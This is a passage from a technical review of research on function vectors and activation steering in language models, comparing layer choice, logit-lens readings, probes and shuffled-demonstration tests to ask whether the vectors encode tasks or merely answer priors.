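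*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* uses the six main tasks of Todd and colleagues but adds the average residual-stream state from the same layer, so the added vector grows with the residual stream. The researchers also tried eight multipliers from 0.5 to 5. In GPT-J, accuracy always peaked between layers 12 and 14, and a multiplier of 2 was enough to reach the peak on every task. In GPT-NeoX, the best layers were 12 to 16 of 44, with multipliers of 1.5 or 2.

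Choosing the strength and layer well makes a large difference. With tuning, these average states reach a mean accuracy of 47% over five tasks in GPT-J. Todd and colleagues got 9.5% from similar averages over six tasks, although the prompts and the selection of queries also differed. Tuning the strength did not, however, move the best layer towards the end of the model.

This is informative because an average state from a late layer should resemble an answer prior. In late layers, the state at the last token mostly favours particular next words, so averaging over many countries should leave a preference for capital cities. However, the paper's main text describes a search over every layer, while its appendix lists only layers 9 to 16 as the relevant ones in GPT-J. If the search stopped at layer 16, it provides no evidence about the last 11 layers.

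Vectors that steer general behaviour follow a similar pattern. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) tested multipliers from 0.5 to 300 at eight layers between 0 and 31, for traits such as sycophancy and wealth-seeking, and found layers 10 and 15 the most effective. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested layers 1 to 31 with a vector meant to make a model write more like a human user. The effect peaked at layers 11 to 13. From layer 19 on, a stronger injection helped little or not at all and sometimes worsened the scores, though the paper tested only a threefold range of strengths.

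Size probably doesn't fully explain the late drop. But results for traits like sycophancy, which shape a whole reply, may not carry over to a vector that has to produce one particular word.

### Vectors trained for a given layer

Training a vector for each layer largely avoids the problem of choosing its length. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) use gradient descent to train a vector that, when added to the state at a chosen layer, makes the model answer zero-shot prompts correctly. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on capitals, capitalization, antonyms and four classification datasets. In early layers, the trained vectors match or exceed the accuracy of prompts with eight demonstrations. Their accuracy falls with depth but remains substantial in late layers, where extracted vectors do very badly. The researchers conclude that there is no critical depth beyond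 which a model can't use an injected vector.

A vector added after the last layer is essentially a prior over answers, so training it amounts to searching for the best prior, which may boost some answers more than others. The accuracy of vectors trained in the last layers therefore estimates what priming alone can achieve, and the higher accuracy of those trained in early layers shows what later computation adds. The average over these seven datasets is hard to interpret for the question of capitals, because a well-chosen prior over two or three labels can greatly improve accuracy in classification.

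The trained vectors also work when injected at other positions, such as the fourth token of the prompt. A vector injected there can affect the answer only through attention heads that bring information to the last token, so it cannot directly change the answer's score.

Yang and colleagues also report that later layers transform an injected vector in a largely linear way. These layers rotate vectors injected early towards the directions that score the task's labels, and mainly stretch vectors injected late. This undermines the second half of the argument from depth. The late drop shows that the middle layers change the vector, but that change could still be linear.

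Suppose that the layers after $\ell$ multiply the vector by a matrix $M_\ell$. Ignoring normalization, the logits then change by

$$E\,M_\ell\,v$$

where $E$ is the unembedding. If $M_\ell$ is the same for every query, this is a fixed answer prior that depends on the middle layers to rotate the vector towards capitals. The priming reading can therefore account for the whole layer profile.

Whether $M_\ell$ is the same for every query depends mostly on the attention heads, which Yang and colleagues identify as the main components that act on the vector. If the attention weights stay fixed, injecting $v$ at the last token makes a head add $\alpha(x)\,Wv$, where $W$ is the head's own matrix and $\alpha(x)$ is the attention weight from the last token to itself. A single head would always favour the same words, more strongly for some queries than for others. Several heads together could favour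 different words for different queries if their weights vary independently. The vector can also change the attention weights. We can distinguish these cases from the word probabilities but not from the layer profile.

### Which words become more likely

For a word $y$ and a query $x$, Todd and colleagues measure the change in log probability,

$$\Delta(y\mid x) = \log p(y\mid x, v) - \log p_0(y\mid x)$$

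where $p_0$ is the probability without the vector. An increase of $\Delta$ multiplies the probability by $e^\Delta$. They give a few examples for three tasks. The table shows the changes that the country-capital vector causes, counting only the first token of each word.

| Word | After "South Africa" | Factor | After "Syria" | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretoria | +4.7 | 110 | not among the top five | |
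| Damascus | not among the top five | | +4.9 | 134 |
| London | +1.3 | 3.7 | +2.2 | 9.0 |
| Moscow | +1.1 | 3.0 | +2.1 | 8.2 |
| Paris | +1.0 | 2.7 | +2.1 | 8.2 |
| Bangkok | +0.3 | 1.3 | +1.3 | 3.7 |

A fixed answer prior changes the odds between two words, $y$ and $y'$, by the same factor after every query $x$, so the difference between their changes in log-probability, $\Delta(y\mid x) - \Delta(y'\mid x)$, cannot depend on $x$.

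The four famous capitals behave almost exactly like this. After "South Africa", London gains 0.2 more than Moscow and 1.0 more than Bangkok. After "Syria", it gains 0.1 more than Moscow and 0.9 more than Bangkok. All four gain about 1 more after "Syria" than after "South Africa". A fixed prior allows this because the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one differs between queries. These numbers suggest that part of the vector's effect is a general preference for capitals.

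Pretoria's gains do not fit a fixed prior. Pretoria gains 3.4 more than London after "South Africa", so under a fixed prior it would also gain 3.4 more than London after "Syria". London gains 2.2 there, so Pretoria would gain $2.2 + 3.4 = 5.6$, more than Damascus and enough to top the list for Syria. But the five largest gains listed for Syria belong to Damascus, Raqqa, Aleppo and the fragments "Tart" and "Dam", and the smallest of them is 3.8.

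The lists even seem to rule out a prior whose strength varies with the query. Damascus gains at least 1.1 more than Pretoria after "Syria", but at least 1.0 less after "South Africa", where the fifth-largest gain is 3.7. A prior that only gets stronger or weaker can't change which of the two words gains more.

This inference assumes that the lists cover the whole vocabulary. Todd and colleagues define the measure over "a set of relevant tokens", and if they chose that set separately for each country, Pretoria may never have been a candidate for the Syrian list. Measuring Pretoria after "Syria" and Damascus after "South Africa" would settle the matter for this pair. Measuring every capital after every country would settle it for the task, because we could then calculate

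$$r(x,y) = \Delta(y\mid x) - \bar\Delta(y) - \bar\Delta(x) + \bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta(y)$ is the average change of one capital over all countries, $\bar\Delta(x)$ the average change of all capitals after one country, and $\bar\Delta$ the overall average. With a fixed prior, $r$ would be zero everywhere.

The injection raised Pretoria's natural-log probability by 4.7. Because no probability can exceed 1, the unsteered model must have given Pretoria less than $e^{-4.7}$, or 0.9%. Without the exact starting probabilities, the published numbers don't show whether the injection made Pretoria the top choice.

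### The right answer and its neighbours

Other South African cities gain nearly as much as Pretoria. The first token of Johannesburg gains 4.2, Durban's 4.0, Cape Town's 3.9 and Kimberley's 3.7. The vector improves Pretoria's odds by a factor of 30 against London, but by a factor of only about 1.6 against Johannesburg. For Syria, it improves the odds of Damascus against Aleppo by a factor of 3. So the vector strongly promotes cities in the right country, and promotes the capital only slightly more than the others.

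If the vector precisely carried out "give the capital of", it should separate Pretoria from Johannesburg more clearly. The pattern looks more like a preference for cities combined with a stronger influence of the query, and the vector would not need to specify an operation to produce that. Or perhaps the vector does specify the operation but GPT-J carries it out imprecisely, since it may associate South Africa with Johannesburg nearly as strongly as with Pretoria.

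The French examples are similar. For "wolf", the vector multiplies the probability of "lou", the start of "loup", by about 540, and that of "ours", French for "bear", by about 490. GPT-J still gets this translation wrong. For "advertisement", the vector raises the first tokens of two valid translations, "annonce" and "publicité", by 7.6 and 6.1. The antonym vector raises "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" after "static" by 3.7 to 4.0 each.

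The words that the vectors decode to gain little from injection. For the antonym vector, "counterpart" gains only 0.4 after "static", and "lesser" loses 0.3. For the French vector, "masc" loses 0.6 after "wolf". Among capitals, Bangkok scores second-highest when decoded directly but gains much less than London. Both these results and the layer profile indicate that the vector's direct effect accounts for little of the change at the output.

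Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors promote plausible answers to the particular query, not just the output vocabulary in general. Their examples support this, but the general effect is still considerable, since London becomes nine times as likely after "Syria". There are too few examples to show how large the query-specific and general effects usually are.

### Two trained vectors that do different jobs

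In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) separate the general preference for answers from the choice among them, using models that process images as well as text. They train two vectors for each task and add them to the input embeddings, the states that enter the first layer. They add the readout vector to the final token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". They add the context vector to most of the remaining prompt, including the question and the image. Training adjusts only the two vectors, not the model's weights, to make the correct answers more likely on prompts with and without demonstrations.

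These vectors come from training on correct answers, whereas function vectors are extracted from the model's activity while it processes demonstrations. The results therefore show that vectors can divide the work in this way, but not that function vectors do.

On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the two vectors raise the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model Idefics2 from 47.6% to 73.4%, compared with 67.6% for sixteen demonstrations. To see what each vector contributes, the researchers then added the trained vectors one at a time, without further training, to 1,000 new prompts from VQAv2 and 1,000 from OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. They checked whether the first token of the correct answer ranked above the first tokens of all other answers in the task, and whether the model produced it.

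Without the context vector or the readout vector, the correct answer often ranked first among the possible answers, but the model almost never gave it. An answer prior would help most in this situation. The context vector alone put the correct answer first on a further 10% of the VQAv2 prompts and 14% of the OK-VQA prompts. The model still gave the correct answer only 0.3% of the time on VQAv2 and 10.5% on OK-VQA, because some word that wasn't an answer usually remained more likely. The readout vector alone made the model answer, and adding both vectors gave the best results.

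The researchers also measured how much of a vector's effect on the final token's state is common to all prompts. If $\delta_i$ is the change for prompt $i$, the common share is

$$\frac{\lVert \operatorname{mean}_i\,\delta_i\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}_i\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if the change is identical for every prompt and 0 if the changes cancel out. Most of the readout vector's effect is common to all prompts, as we would expect from an answer prior. From the middle layers on, most of the context vector's effect is specific to each prompt.

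On yes-or-no questions, the context vector does more than shift the model towards one answer. With only the readout vector, Idefics2 answers "yes" to 45% of the questions whose correct answer is "no". Adding the context vector reduces this to 26%, while the share of "yes" answers stays near 80% on questions whose correct answer is "yes". A general shift towards "no" should have lowered both. Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one also hurts performance more when the context vector is present, so the vector makes the answer depend more on the image.

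This improvement depends on the middle layers. Ding and colleagues let the context vector affect the tokens after the context in only four of the 32 layers at a time. Layers 12 to 15 alone recovered 94% of the gain on yes-or-no questions and layers 16 to 19 recovered 65%, but layers 20 to 31 recovered almost nothing. When they added both vectors after a later layer instead of at the input, the benefit generally shrank with depth. Adding them after the last layer lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level in two of four combinations of model and dataset, partly because a change made there can affect only the first token of the answer.

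Splitting the task between two vectors is not necessary, however. When the researchers trained only one vector from the start, the context vector reached 72.8% on VQAv2 and the readout vector 71.8%, compared with 73.5% for both in the same experiment. So a single vector at the end of the prompt, close to where researchers inject function vectors, can perform nearly as well as both if it is trained alone.

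The method also works on text. The two trained vectors average 91.5% accuracy across Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks and five language models, including GPT-J, compared with 48.2% for function vectors and 75.8% for task vectors. The gap is large enough that the trained vectors probably affect the model in ways the extracted ones do not, so we can't assume that a function vector contains the same two parts.

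## Steering toward answers that the logit lens does not show

If a function vector pushed a model directly towards certain words, those words should be visible in the hidden states soon after the injection. Nadaf compared how well function vectors steer a model with how well the logit lens reads the right answer from its hidden states, expecting to find tasks where the lens succeeds and steering fails. More often, steering succeeded where the lens failed, and Nadaf took this as further evidence that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers. But the main lens readings come from prompts without the vector, and steering and lens accuracy use different scoring rules, so the comparison supports a much weaker conclusion.

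### Steering accuracy and lens readings

Nadaf gives each of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models two scores. The steering score is the model's accuracy with the vector at its best layer and strength. For the lens score, the model processes a query in a template such as "The capital of {X} is", without demonstrations or a vector. Nadaf applies the lens to the last token's state at every layer, measures how often the first token of the right answer is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, and uses the result from the best layer. For either score, a value above 0.10 counts as success.

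| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Both methods usually succeed, but in ten cases steering succeeds and the logit lens doesn't. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering scores 0.880 and the lens 0.056. For naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned version, the scores are 0.960 and 0.047.

The 0.880 is for the best of eight templates, "country_capital: {X} →". The average over all eight is 0.665, still far above 0.056, but the choice of template matters more for the counts in the table. Naming a thing's category counts as steerable in base Llama, although its average is only 0.085. Elsewhere in the paper, Nadaf requires the average to exceed 0.10. Applying that rule to the published scores gives nine cases of steering without decoding and eight of decoding without steering, instead of ten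 and three.

This recount is somewhat unfair to steering, because the lens scores also seem to come from the best template (0.056 is exactly 5 of 90 capitals). In addition, three of the eight cases involve rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment, where the lens only had to show whether a state leaned towards positive or negative words. Even so, decoding without steering appears rare largely because the best template was picked.

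### What a reading without the vector can show

The 0.056 for capitals comes from the last of Llama's 32 layers, where the logit lens performs the same computation that produces the model's output. The gap between 0.880 and 0.056 is therefore largely the difference between Llama's output with and without the vector. Any vector that works well on prompts the model otherwise fails will produce such a gap, whether it encodes an operation or only makes certain answers more likely.

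A count of the top ten tokens also can't rule out the priming reading. "Lima" might be only the fortieth most likely word after "The capital of Peru is" and still be the most likely capital. An equal boost to all capitals could then make it the answer. Ranking the capitals against one another in the unsteered states would test this, but the published scores don't include such a ranking.

The low reading is itself odd, because the natural next word after a template such as "The capital of Peru is" is already a capital. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the lens to Llama 3.1 8B on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and found that the right country ranked first 68% of the time at the best layer. Those prompts call for the country rather than the capital and are worded differently, but ranking first is a stricter standard than ranking in the top ten. Nadaf's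 lens also finds 93% of capitals in the base version of Gemma 2 9B. The models may differ that much, or the lens test may have checked for the wrong token in Llama.

### The tuned lens

A tuned lens translates each layer's state before decoding it, in case a middle layer represents the answer differently from the last layer. The translators that Nadaf also used to decode the vectors closed only one of 14 gaps, on the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Llama. The reading there rose from 0.047 to 0.128, while for capitals in the base version it stayed at 0.056.

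There are 14 gaps here rather than ten because the two counts score the sentiment task differently. The original table counted the task as decoded if the state favored the correct sentiment, which guessing would achieve about half the time. The ordinary rule requires the first token of the answer to be in the top ten, and five models that passed under the original rule fail under this one. The totals fit this explanation, since the number of cases the lens can decode falls from 61 to 56. Steering succeeds in four of those five models, which accounts for the four extra gaps, and fails in the base version of Mistral.

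The tuned lens's failure to show the answers is very weak evidence about function vectors. Nadaf presents this lens as a check on whether the answers were there in another form, but each translator was trained to turn a layer's state into the final state of the same unsteered run. A perfect translator would therefore reproduce the unsteered model's output, which lacks the answers. The tuned lens could reveal an answer that the logit lens missed only if later layers went on to lose that answer, or if a translation error happened to favour it.

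### A probe with shuffled labels

A trained probe doesn't have this limitation, because it learns from the correct answers. Nadaf trained small two-layer networks as probes to predict the first token of the answer from the unsteered state at every second layer. Nadaf held out a fifth of the inputs from training in all eight templates, so the probes were tested on countries or words that were not in their training data.

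Such a network might succeed by learning things unrelated to the query. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical probe after reassigning the answers at random, so that "Peru" might go with "Paris" in every template. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy with true answers} - \text{accuracy with reassigned answers}$$

The probe counts as successful if it ranks the right token in its top ten at least 10% of the time and its selectivity is at least 0.05. It meets both criteria in five of the original ten cases, which are listed first in the table. The steering scores are again from the best template.

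| Task | Model | Steering | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama, base | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Categories | Llama, base | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| First letter | Llama, instruct | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| First letter | Gemma, instruct | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Capitals | Mistral, instruct | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |
| First letter | Llama, base | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
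| Object colour | Llama, base | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Object colour | Gemma, instruct | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Object colour | Mistral, instruct | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| Synonyms | Mistral, instruct | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

Object colour shows why the control is necessary. The probe scores above 0.8 in all six models, but this is not strong evidence that the states contain the object's colour. The task has only about eight different answers and the probe gets ten guesses, so it can nearly always be right by listing the common colours every time, without using the state. The control probe does the same with randomly assigned colours and scores even higher.

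The test for colours couldn't have detected information specific to the object, so the decoders' failure to find any doesn't support Nadaf's reading of the result as the strongest form of steering without decoding. Ten guesses cover almost every possible answer, so a probe that recovers each object's colour gets nearly the same score as one that recovers none. Counting only the probe's first guess would distinguish them. Until someone does that, three of the five remaining gaps are untested.

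The opposite problem affects tasks in which each input has its own answer. If Peru is held out, "Lima" never appears among the training answers, and the probe, a network trained from scratch, has practically no way to learn to output it. In the base version of Gemma, the probe finds no capitals, plurals or past tenses, while the logit lens finds 93%, 80% and 67% of them, so the information is there but the probe can't output it. The failure on synonyms in Mistral may have the same cause.

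This also makes the probe's success on capitals in Llama hard to interpret. Nadaf infers from the score of 0.396 at layer 2 that the link between country and capital is present almost from the start. But the probe's correct guesses presumably come from capitals that share a first token with some capital in the training set. If so, the probe might have learned mainly which first tokens are common. The control would detect this only if the reassigned answers kept the original frequencies, but the paper describes drawing them uniformly from the set of answers, which could remove those differences.

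Billa's probe can output answers it did not see in training, because it learns a correction to the state and then applies the model's own unembedding, which can produce any word. In Gemma 2 2B, the probe named the right country for every geography prompt, while the logit lens did so for 28%. However, Billa held out prompts rather than countries and reports no shuffled control for this result, so the probe may have memorized some answers.

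The most convincing success is the first-letter task in Gemma. Letters recur across words, so a probe can identify the first letter of a word that was absent from its training data. The probe scores 0.912, far above the control's 0.346, so the unsteered state seems to contain the answer in a form that the logit lens does not show. This is evidence about how Gemma represents letters, and only indirectly about what the vector adds.

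### Readings after steering

Finding out what the vector does to the states requires decoding them after the injection. Nadaf did this with the logit lens and found a large difference between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the reading for one object-colour template from 0.012 to 0.918. In base Llama, the reading after steering never exceeded 0.078 for capitals or 0.035 for first letters, in any template or later layer.

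Nadaf suggests two mechanisms. In Mistral, the vector may cause the model to represent the answer in its states in a form that the unembedding can decode. In Llama and Gemma, it may change which positions attention heads attend to or which parts of the perceptrons respond, without leaving a visible trace in the states.

The families are less distinct than this suggests. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens reading for capitals changes by only 0.078, and Nadaf acknowledges that the mechanism may vary by task within a family. In both versions of Llama, steering works better on tasks where the lens reading changes more, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 over the 12 tasks. So steering in Llama does visibly change the lens reading on many tasks, and the exceptions are mainly tasks that the lens could not decode in the first place.

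For these tasks there is a more basic difficulty. Whatever the vector does in the middle layers, it has to change the final state in order to change the output. If the model's first generated token is the one that the lens is looking for, that token ranks first at the last layer and therefore counts in the top ten. So, for the same prompts and the same injection,

$$\text{answers that begin with the expected token} \;\le\; \text{top-10 reading at the last layer}$$

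The best template for capitals has a steering accuracy of 0.880, but the logit lens places the expected token among the ten most likely for at most 0.078 of the queries. If the logit lens readings include the last layer, about 80% of the queries must have been counted as correct even though the expected token was not among the model's ten most likely first tokens. In that case, a hidden pathway can't explain the gap, because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's actual output probabilities. Most of the gap must then come from how the two measurements were made.

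The paper's methods could produce this mismatch. Steering is scored as correct if the right capital appears anywhere in five generated tokens, even after a quotation mark or an article. The lens score is based only on the answer's first token. A word with a space before it is also a different token from the same word without one. Nadaf encoded each answer both ways and used whichever produced "a valid first token", which could have been the wrong one for some templates. The readings after steering may also have used a weaker injection or stopped before the last layer, in which case they can't be compared with an accuracy of 0.880.

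The first-letter task shows the mismatch without steering. Averaged over templates, instruction-tuned Gemma outputs the right letter 41% of the time with no vector and no demonstrations. The lens, at its best layer, ranks the letter in the top ten for only 8.1% of words. Base Llama gets 17% right and has a lens reading of zero. If both scores measured the same thing, the reading at the last layer would be at least as high as the accuracy.

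Accepting a match anywhere in the output is very lenient when the answer is a single letter, because the model generates three tokens, which almost always contain several letters. The match probably ignores case, since Nadaf marks only the capitalization task as case-sensitive. If so, the output "the letter" would count as correct for the first letter of "tree", "house" or "lemon". Three of the ten cases of steering without decoding are first-letter tasks, including the one with the largest gap.

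Tokenizer differences may explain part of the contrast between Mistral and the other models. Mistral's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, Llama's 128,000 and Gemma's 256,000. With a smaller vocabulary, a model splits more words into short pieces, and a piece that begins many words is more likely to appear in the lens's top ten. In the base version of Mistral, the lens score for translation into Spanish is a perfect 1.000 before any steering, though the model translates only 59% of the words correctly on average. The lens score may reflect little more than plausible beginnings of Spanish words. Steering reaches 0.92 on this task, which contradicts Nadaf's claim that steering beats the lens for every task on every model.

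Checking all this would take little extra work, since the same run could record the first generated token and the lens reading at the last layer, which should agree. Nadaf's study is a single-author preprint, and as of October 2026 no independent replication seems to have appeared. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites Nadaf's result, without testing it, as the inverse of its own finding that information about a medical language model's failures can be decodable from the model's states even when a fixed steering direction can't correct them.

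### Early injection and late answers

The difference in timing is more reliable, because it comes from tasks that the lens can eventually decode. For plurals in the base version of Llama, the vector works best at layer 8 on average, and the lens first decodes the right plural from the unsteered model's states at layer 24. Across all cases where both layers are defined, the median gap is 12 layers and the largest is 26. Choosing the layer with the best accuracy may shift some of these numbers, but probably not by 12 layers.

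Vectors built to favor a single answer behave differently. Billa averaged the model's states on prompts answered by one chosen word, subtracted the average state on prompts with other answers, and added the difference to the states on those other prompts. The difference is an answer direction by construction. In Gemma 2 2B, adding it raised the chosen word's probability only in late layers, where answers had begun to appear in the logit lens. Adding it at the middle layer had almost no effect.

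Billa also found that lens accuracy predicts which concepts can be steered. Over 24 concept families with two possible answers each, the best lens accuracy and the largest steering effect had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Lens accuracy and steering effect agree across layers partly because both rise with depth. For five broader tasks in Gemma, controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation across layers from 0.78 to 0.51. When the tasks were compared with one another, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

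These results don't contradict the early effect of function vectors, since Billa steers towards one word and Nadaf towards a task. Together, the two findings are evidence against the simplest priming account, in which a function vector is just an average of answer directions. Such a vector should work best in late layers, as Billa's vectors do. The sharp drop in effect that Todd and colleagues found in late layers is further evidence against this account.

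However, the early effect does not require the vector to encode an operation. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar order in omni-modal models, which process several kinds of input such as text, images and sound. Steering worked best at an earlier layer than the one where probes were most accurate, and the logit lens showed a commitment to a particular token only after that. The proposed explanation is that the state in earlier layers already contains the relevant information but is still easy to change. A rule based on the amount of information present and the amount of remaining processing predicted the best steering layer exactly in a Qwen model and within one layer in Phi-4, but in MiniCPM the best layer was much later than predicted.

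The best direction for reading a state also need not be the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred probing and steering directions between language models across three families. The probes kept most of their accuracy, while the steering directions lost more of their effect in most pairs of models. A mismatch between decoding and steering therefore seems to be common, and it does not by itself show that a vector contains an instruction.

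After an injection at layer 8, the later layers might form the plural of "dog", or they might turn the vector into a preference for plural nouns in general. In both cases, "dogs" becomes readable with the logit lens long after the injection. Tracking all the plurals through the layers of a steered run would help distinguish these cases better than tracking only "dogs". If "cats" and "tables" rise along with "dogs" after the query "dog", and "dogs" keeps the same lead over them it had without the vector, the later layers are producing an answer prior.

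## Tests that keep the answer words fixed and change the task

Making plural nouns more likely may be enough to turn "dog" into "dogs", because "dog" strongly suggests only one plural. But "Monday" suggests both "Tuesday" and "Sunday", so making all names of days equally more likely can't determine whether the model gives the next day or the previous one. Tasks that share answer words are therefore better than other tests at showing whether a function vector encodes a task or only makes certain answer words more likely.

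### Shuffled demonstrations

A weaker version of the test uses a prompt that already shows the answer class. The prompt "France: Lima, Japan: Paris, Peru:" shows that the answers are capitals, but not which capital belongs to which country. A vector that only made capitals more likely should help little here. Todd and colleagues added their function vectors to such prompts, with ten wrongly paired demonstrations each, and got large gains in accuracy in all three models. The table compares these results with those on bare prompts. "Gap closed" is the gain as a share of the distance to 100%, which is the accuracy with correct demonstrations on these queries.

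| Model | Shuffled prompt | With vector | Gap closed | Bare prompt | With vector | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 85% | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 86% | 6.7% | 57.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 93% | 8.2% | 83.8% | 82% |

The vector closes more of the gap when the prompt already shows the answer class. We would expect the opposite if the vector mainly supplied that class. The simplest explanation is that the wrong pairs supply the format and the answer class, while the vector helps the model choose the right answer.

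The average residual-stream state gives an even sharper contrast in GPT-J. Adding it to a bare prompt hardly helps, but adding it to a shuffled prompt, which already establishes that capitals are wanted, raises accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%. Part of the difference may arise because a whole state taken from a prompt with demonstrations probably disturbs a similar prompt less than it disturbs a bare one.

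These numbers rule out an equal boost to all capitals only if the model's wrong answers on shuffled prompts are also capitals. Most of them probably are after ten examples, but the paper doesn't report the share. A boost that is larger for some capitals than others could also help a little by correcting a bias towards famous ones.

A sceptic can also reply that wrong pairs mislead the model as well as showing it the answer class. The model may copy a capital from the demonstrations or treat any capital as acceptable. The vector might help by weakening this influence, so that the model falls back on its ordinary association between Peru and Lima. That effect would be the same for every task, and the vector would not need to encode an operation. Adding the antonym vector to shuffled prompts about capitals would test this, because a vector that only weakens the influence of bad examples should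 help regardless of which task it came from.

The choice of heads makes the sceptic's reply harder to dismiss. Todd and colleagues selected heads that raised the right answer's probability on shuffled prompts, then evaluated the vector on the same kind of prompt. This procedure may favour any head that counteracts misleading examples, whether or not it encodes the task. Overfitting to particular queries is a lesser concern, because they ranked the heads over 18 tasks.

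Vectors extracted from written instructions give some support to this worry. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* selected the heads for these vectors by comparison with uninformative instructions, not with shuffled demonstrations. The vectors worked well on bare prompts but poorly on shuffled ones, and the paper attributes the difference partly to how it selected the heads. On the simplest reading of vectors as task encodings, a vector that specifies the operation well enough for a bare prompt should also work on a prompt that shows the kind of answer expected. When the same study built vectors from unrelated heads or from the heads with the lowest scores, accuracy fell to the baseline or below, so a vector from arbitrary heads that have processed the same demonstrations is not enough.

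### A vector from wrong pairs

The most useful control would be a function vector extracted from the shuffled prompts themselves. It would use the same heads and the same sum, but average over prompts with wrong pairs:

$$v_t^{\text{shuf}} = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal A} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t} a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)$$

The vector $v_t^{\text{shuf}}$ would contain whatever the heads extract from the format, the inputs and the answer words. The difference $v_t - v_t^{\text{shuf}}$ would contain what pairing the inputs with their correct answers adds. Todd and colleagues don't report results for either vector, although they ran the model on shuffled prompts to rank the heads.

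If the shuffled vector failed on bare prompts, the failure would be strong evidence against the priming reading, because the vector came from prompts with all the same answer words. Success would be ambiguous, because a jumble of countries and capitals may be enough for the model to recognize the operation "give the capital of". Min and colleagues had found that models often do nearly as well with random labels as with correct ones.

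The next-day and previous-day tasks avoid this ambiguity. If each day in the prompt gets a random day as its answer, the prompts for the two tasks become indistinguishable, so the vectors computed from them would differ only by sampling noise. Any systematic difference between the real vectors for "next" and "previous" must therefore come from how the days are paired with their answers.

### Next and previous items

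Todd and colleagues built two datasets from the same sequences, one pairing each item with the next item and the other with the previous one. The days, months and letters form cycles, so "a" follows "z", but the numbers and Roman numerals do not. A single prompt mixes the sequences. For example, a prompt from the previous-item dataset shows "Friday: Thursday", "six: five" and "a: z" before asking about "September", and the right answer is "August".

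With ten demonstrations, GPT-J and the three Llama 2 models do both tasks fairly well, and usually do better on the next item. The paper plots the accuracy of the injected vectors without listing numbers. In all four models both vectors raise accuracy well above the zero-shot level, with a peak in the early-middle layers and the usual sharp drop about two thirds of the way through. It also gives some sample outputs for GPT-J on bare prompts:

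| Query | No vector | Next-item vector | Previous-item vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| December | December | January | November |
| January | January | February | December |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |
| 21 | I don't know | 22 | 20 |

All fourteen steered answers are right. The rows for "Monday" and "seven" are the most informative, because GPT-J gives the next item for those words without steering but the previous item when the previous-item vector is added. The model's ordinary associations can't explain the steered answers there, since they favor the next item.

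The two sets of demonstrations contain almost the same answer words in almost the same proportions. If the vectors encoded only a preference for those words, that preference would be nearly identical in both, and they would give the same answers. Their answers differ in the samples, which is strong evidence against the most natural form of the priming reading.

However, they don't exclude every fixed prior, because each vector might boost some days more than others. A next-item vector that favours Tuesday over Monday and Monday over Sunday would be enough to explain the two days in the next-item column, and a previous-item vector that favours Saturday over Sunday and Sunday over Tuesday could account for the previous-item column. We need results for all seven days to rule this out.

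### What cycles do and don't rule out

Todd and colleagues use these cycles to extend their argument that a function vector is not a fixed offset between word representations. If adding the same offset $v$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" back into "hot", then $2v=0$. Similarly, if adding $v$ turned each day into the next, seven additions would lead back to the starting day, so $7v=0$. In both cases $v$ would have to be zero, and adding it would not change the word.

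Neither case excludes a fixed prior on the logits. Suppose the unsteered model gives these logits (the numbers are invented):

| Word | After "hot" | After "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 5 |
| cold | 4 | 3 |
| hot | 3 | 4 |

Adding 2 to the scores of both "hot" and "cold" makes "cold" the top answer after "hot", and "hot" the top answer after "cold". The same boost works for both prompts because the main competing word, "the", is not in the answer class and gets no boost.

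The prior can fail when the wrong answer it must overcome is another word from the class. Suppose the model tends to repeat the query, giving the repeated word a logit of 5 and its antonym a logit of 4. Correcting the answer to "hot" requires $b(\text{cold})-b(\text{hot})>1$, and correcting the answer to "cold" requires $b(\text{hot})-b(\text{cold})>1$, so no prior can correct both.

The general version needs only a little more notation. Take a set of queries, and let $r(x)$ be the right answer to query $x$ and $q(x)$ a rival answer. Suppose that both are permutations of the same words, so that every word is the right answer to exactly one query and the rival for exactly one query. The unsteered model's margin is

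$$m_0(x) = s(r(x)\mid x) - s(q(x)\mid x)$$

which is negative if the model prefers the rival. A fixed prior changes it to

$$m(x) = m_0(x) + b(r(x)) - b(q(x))$$

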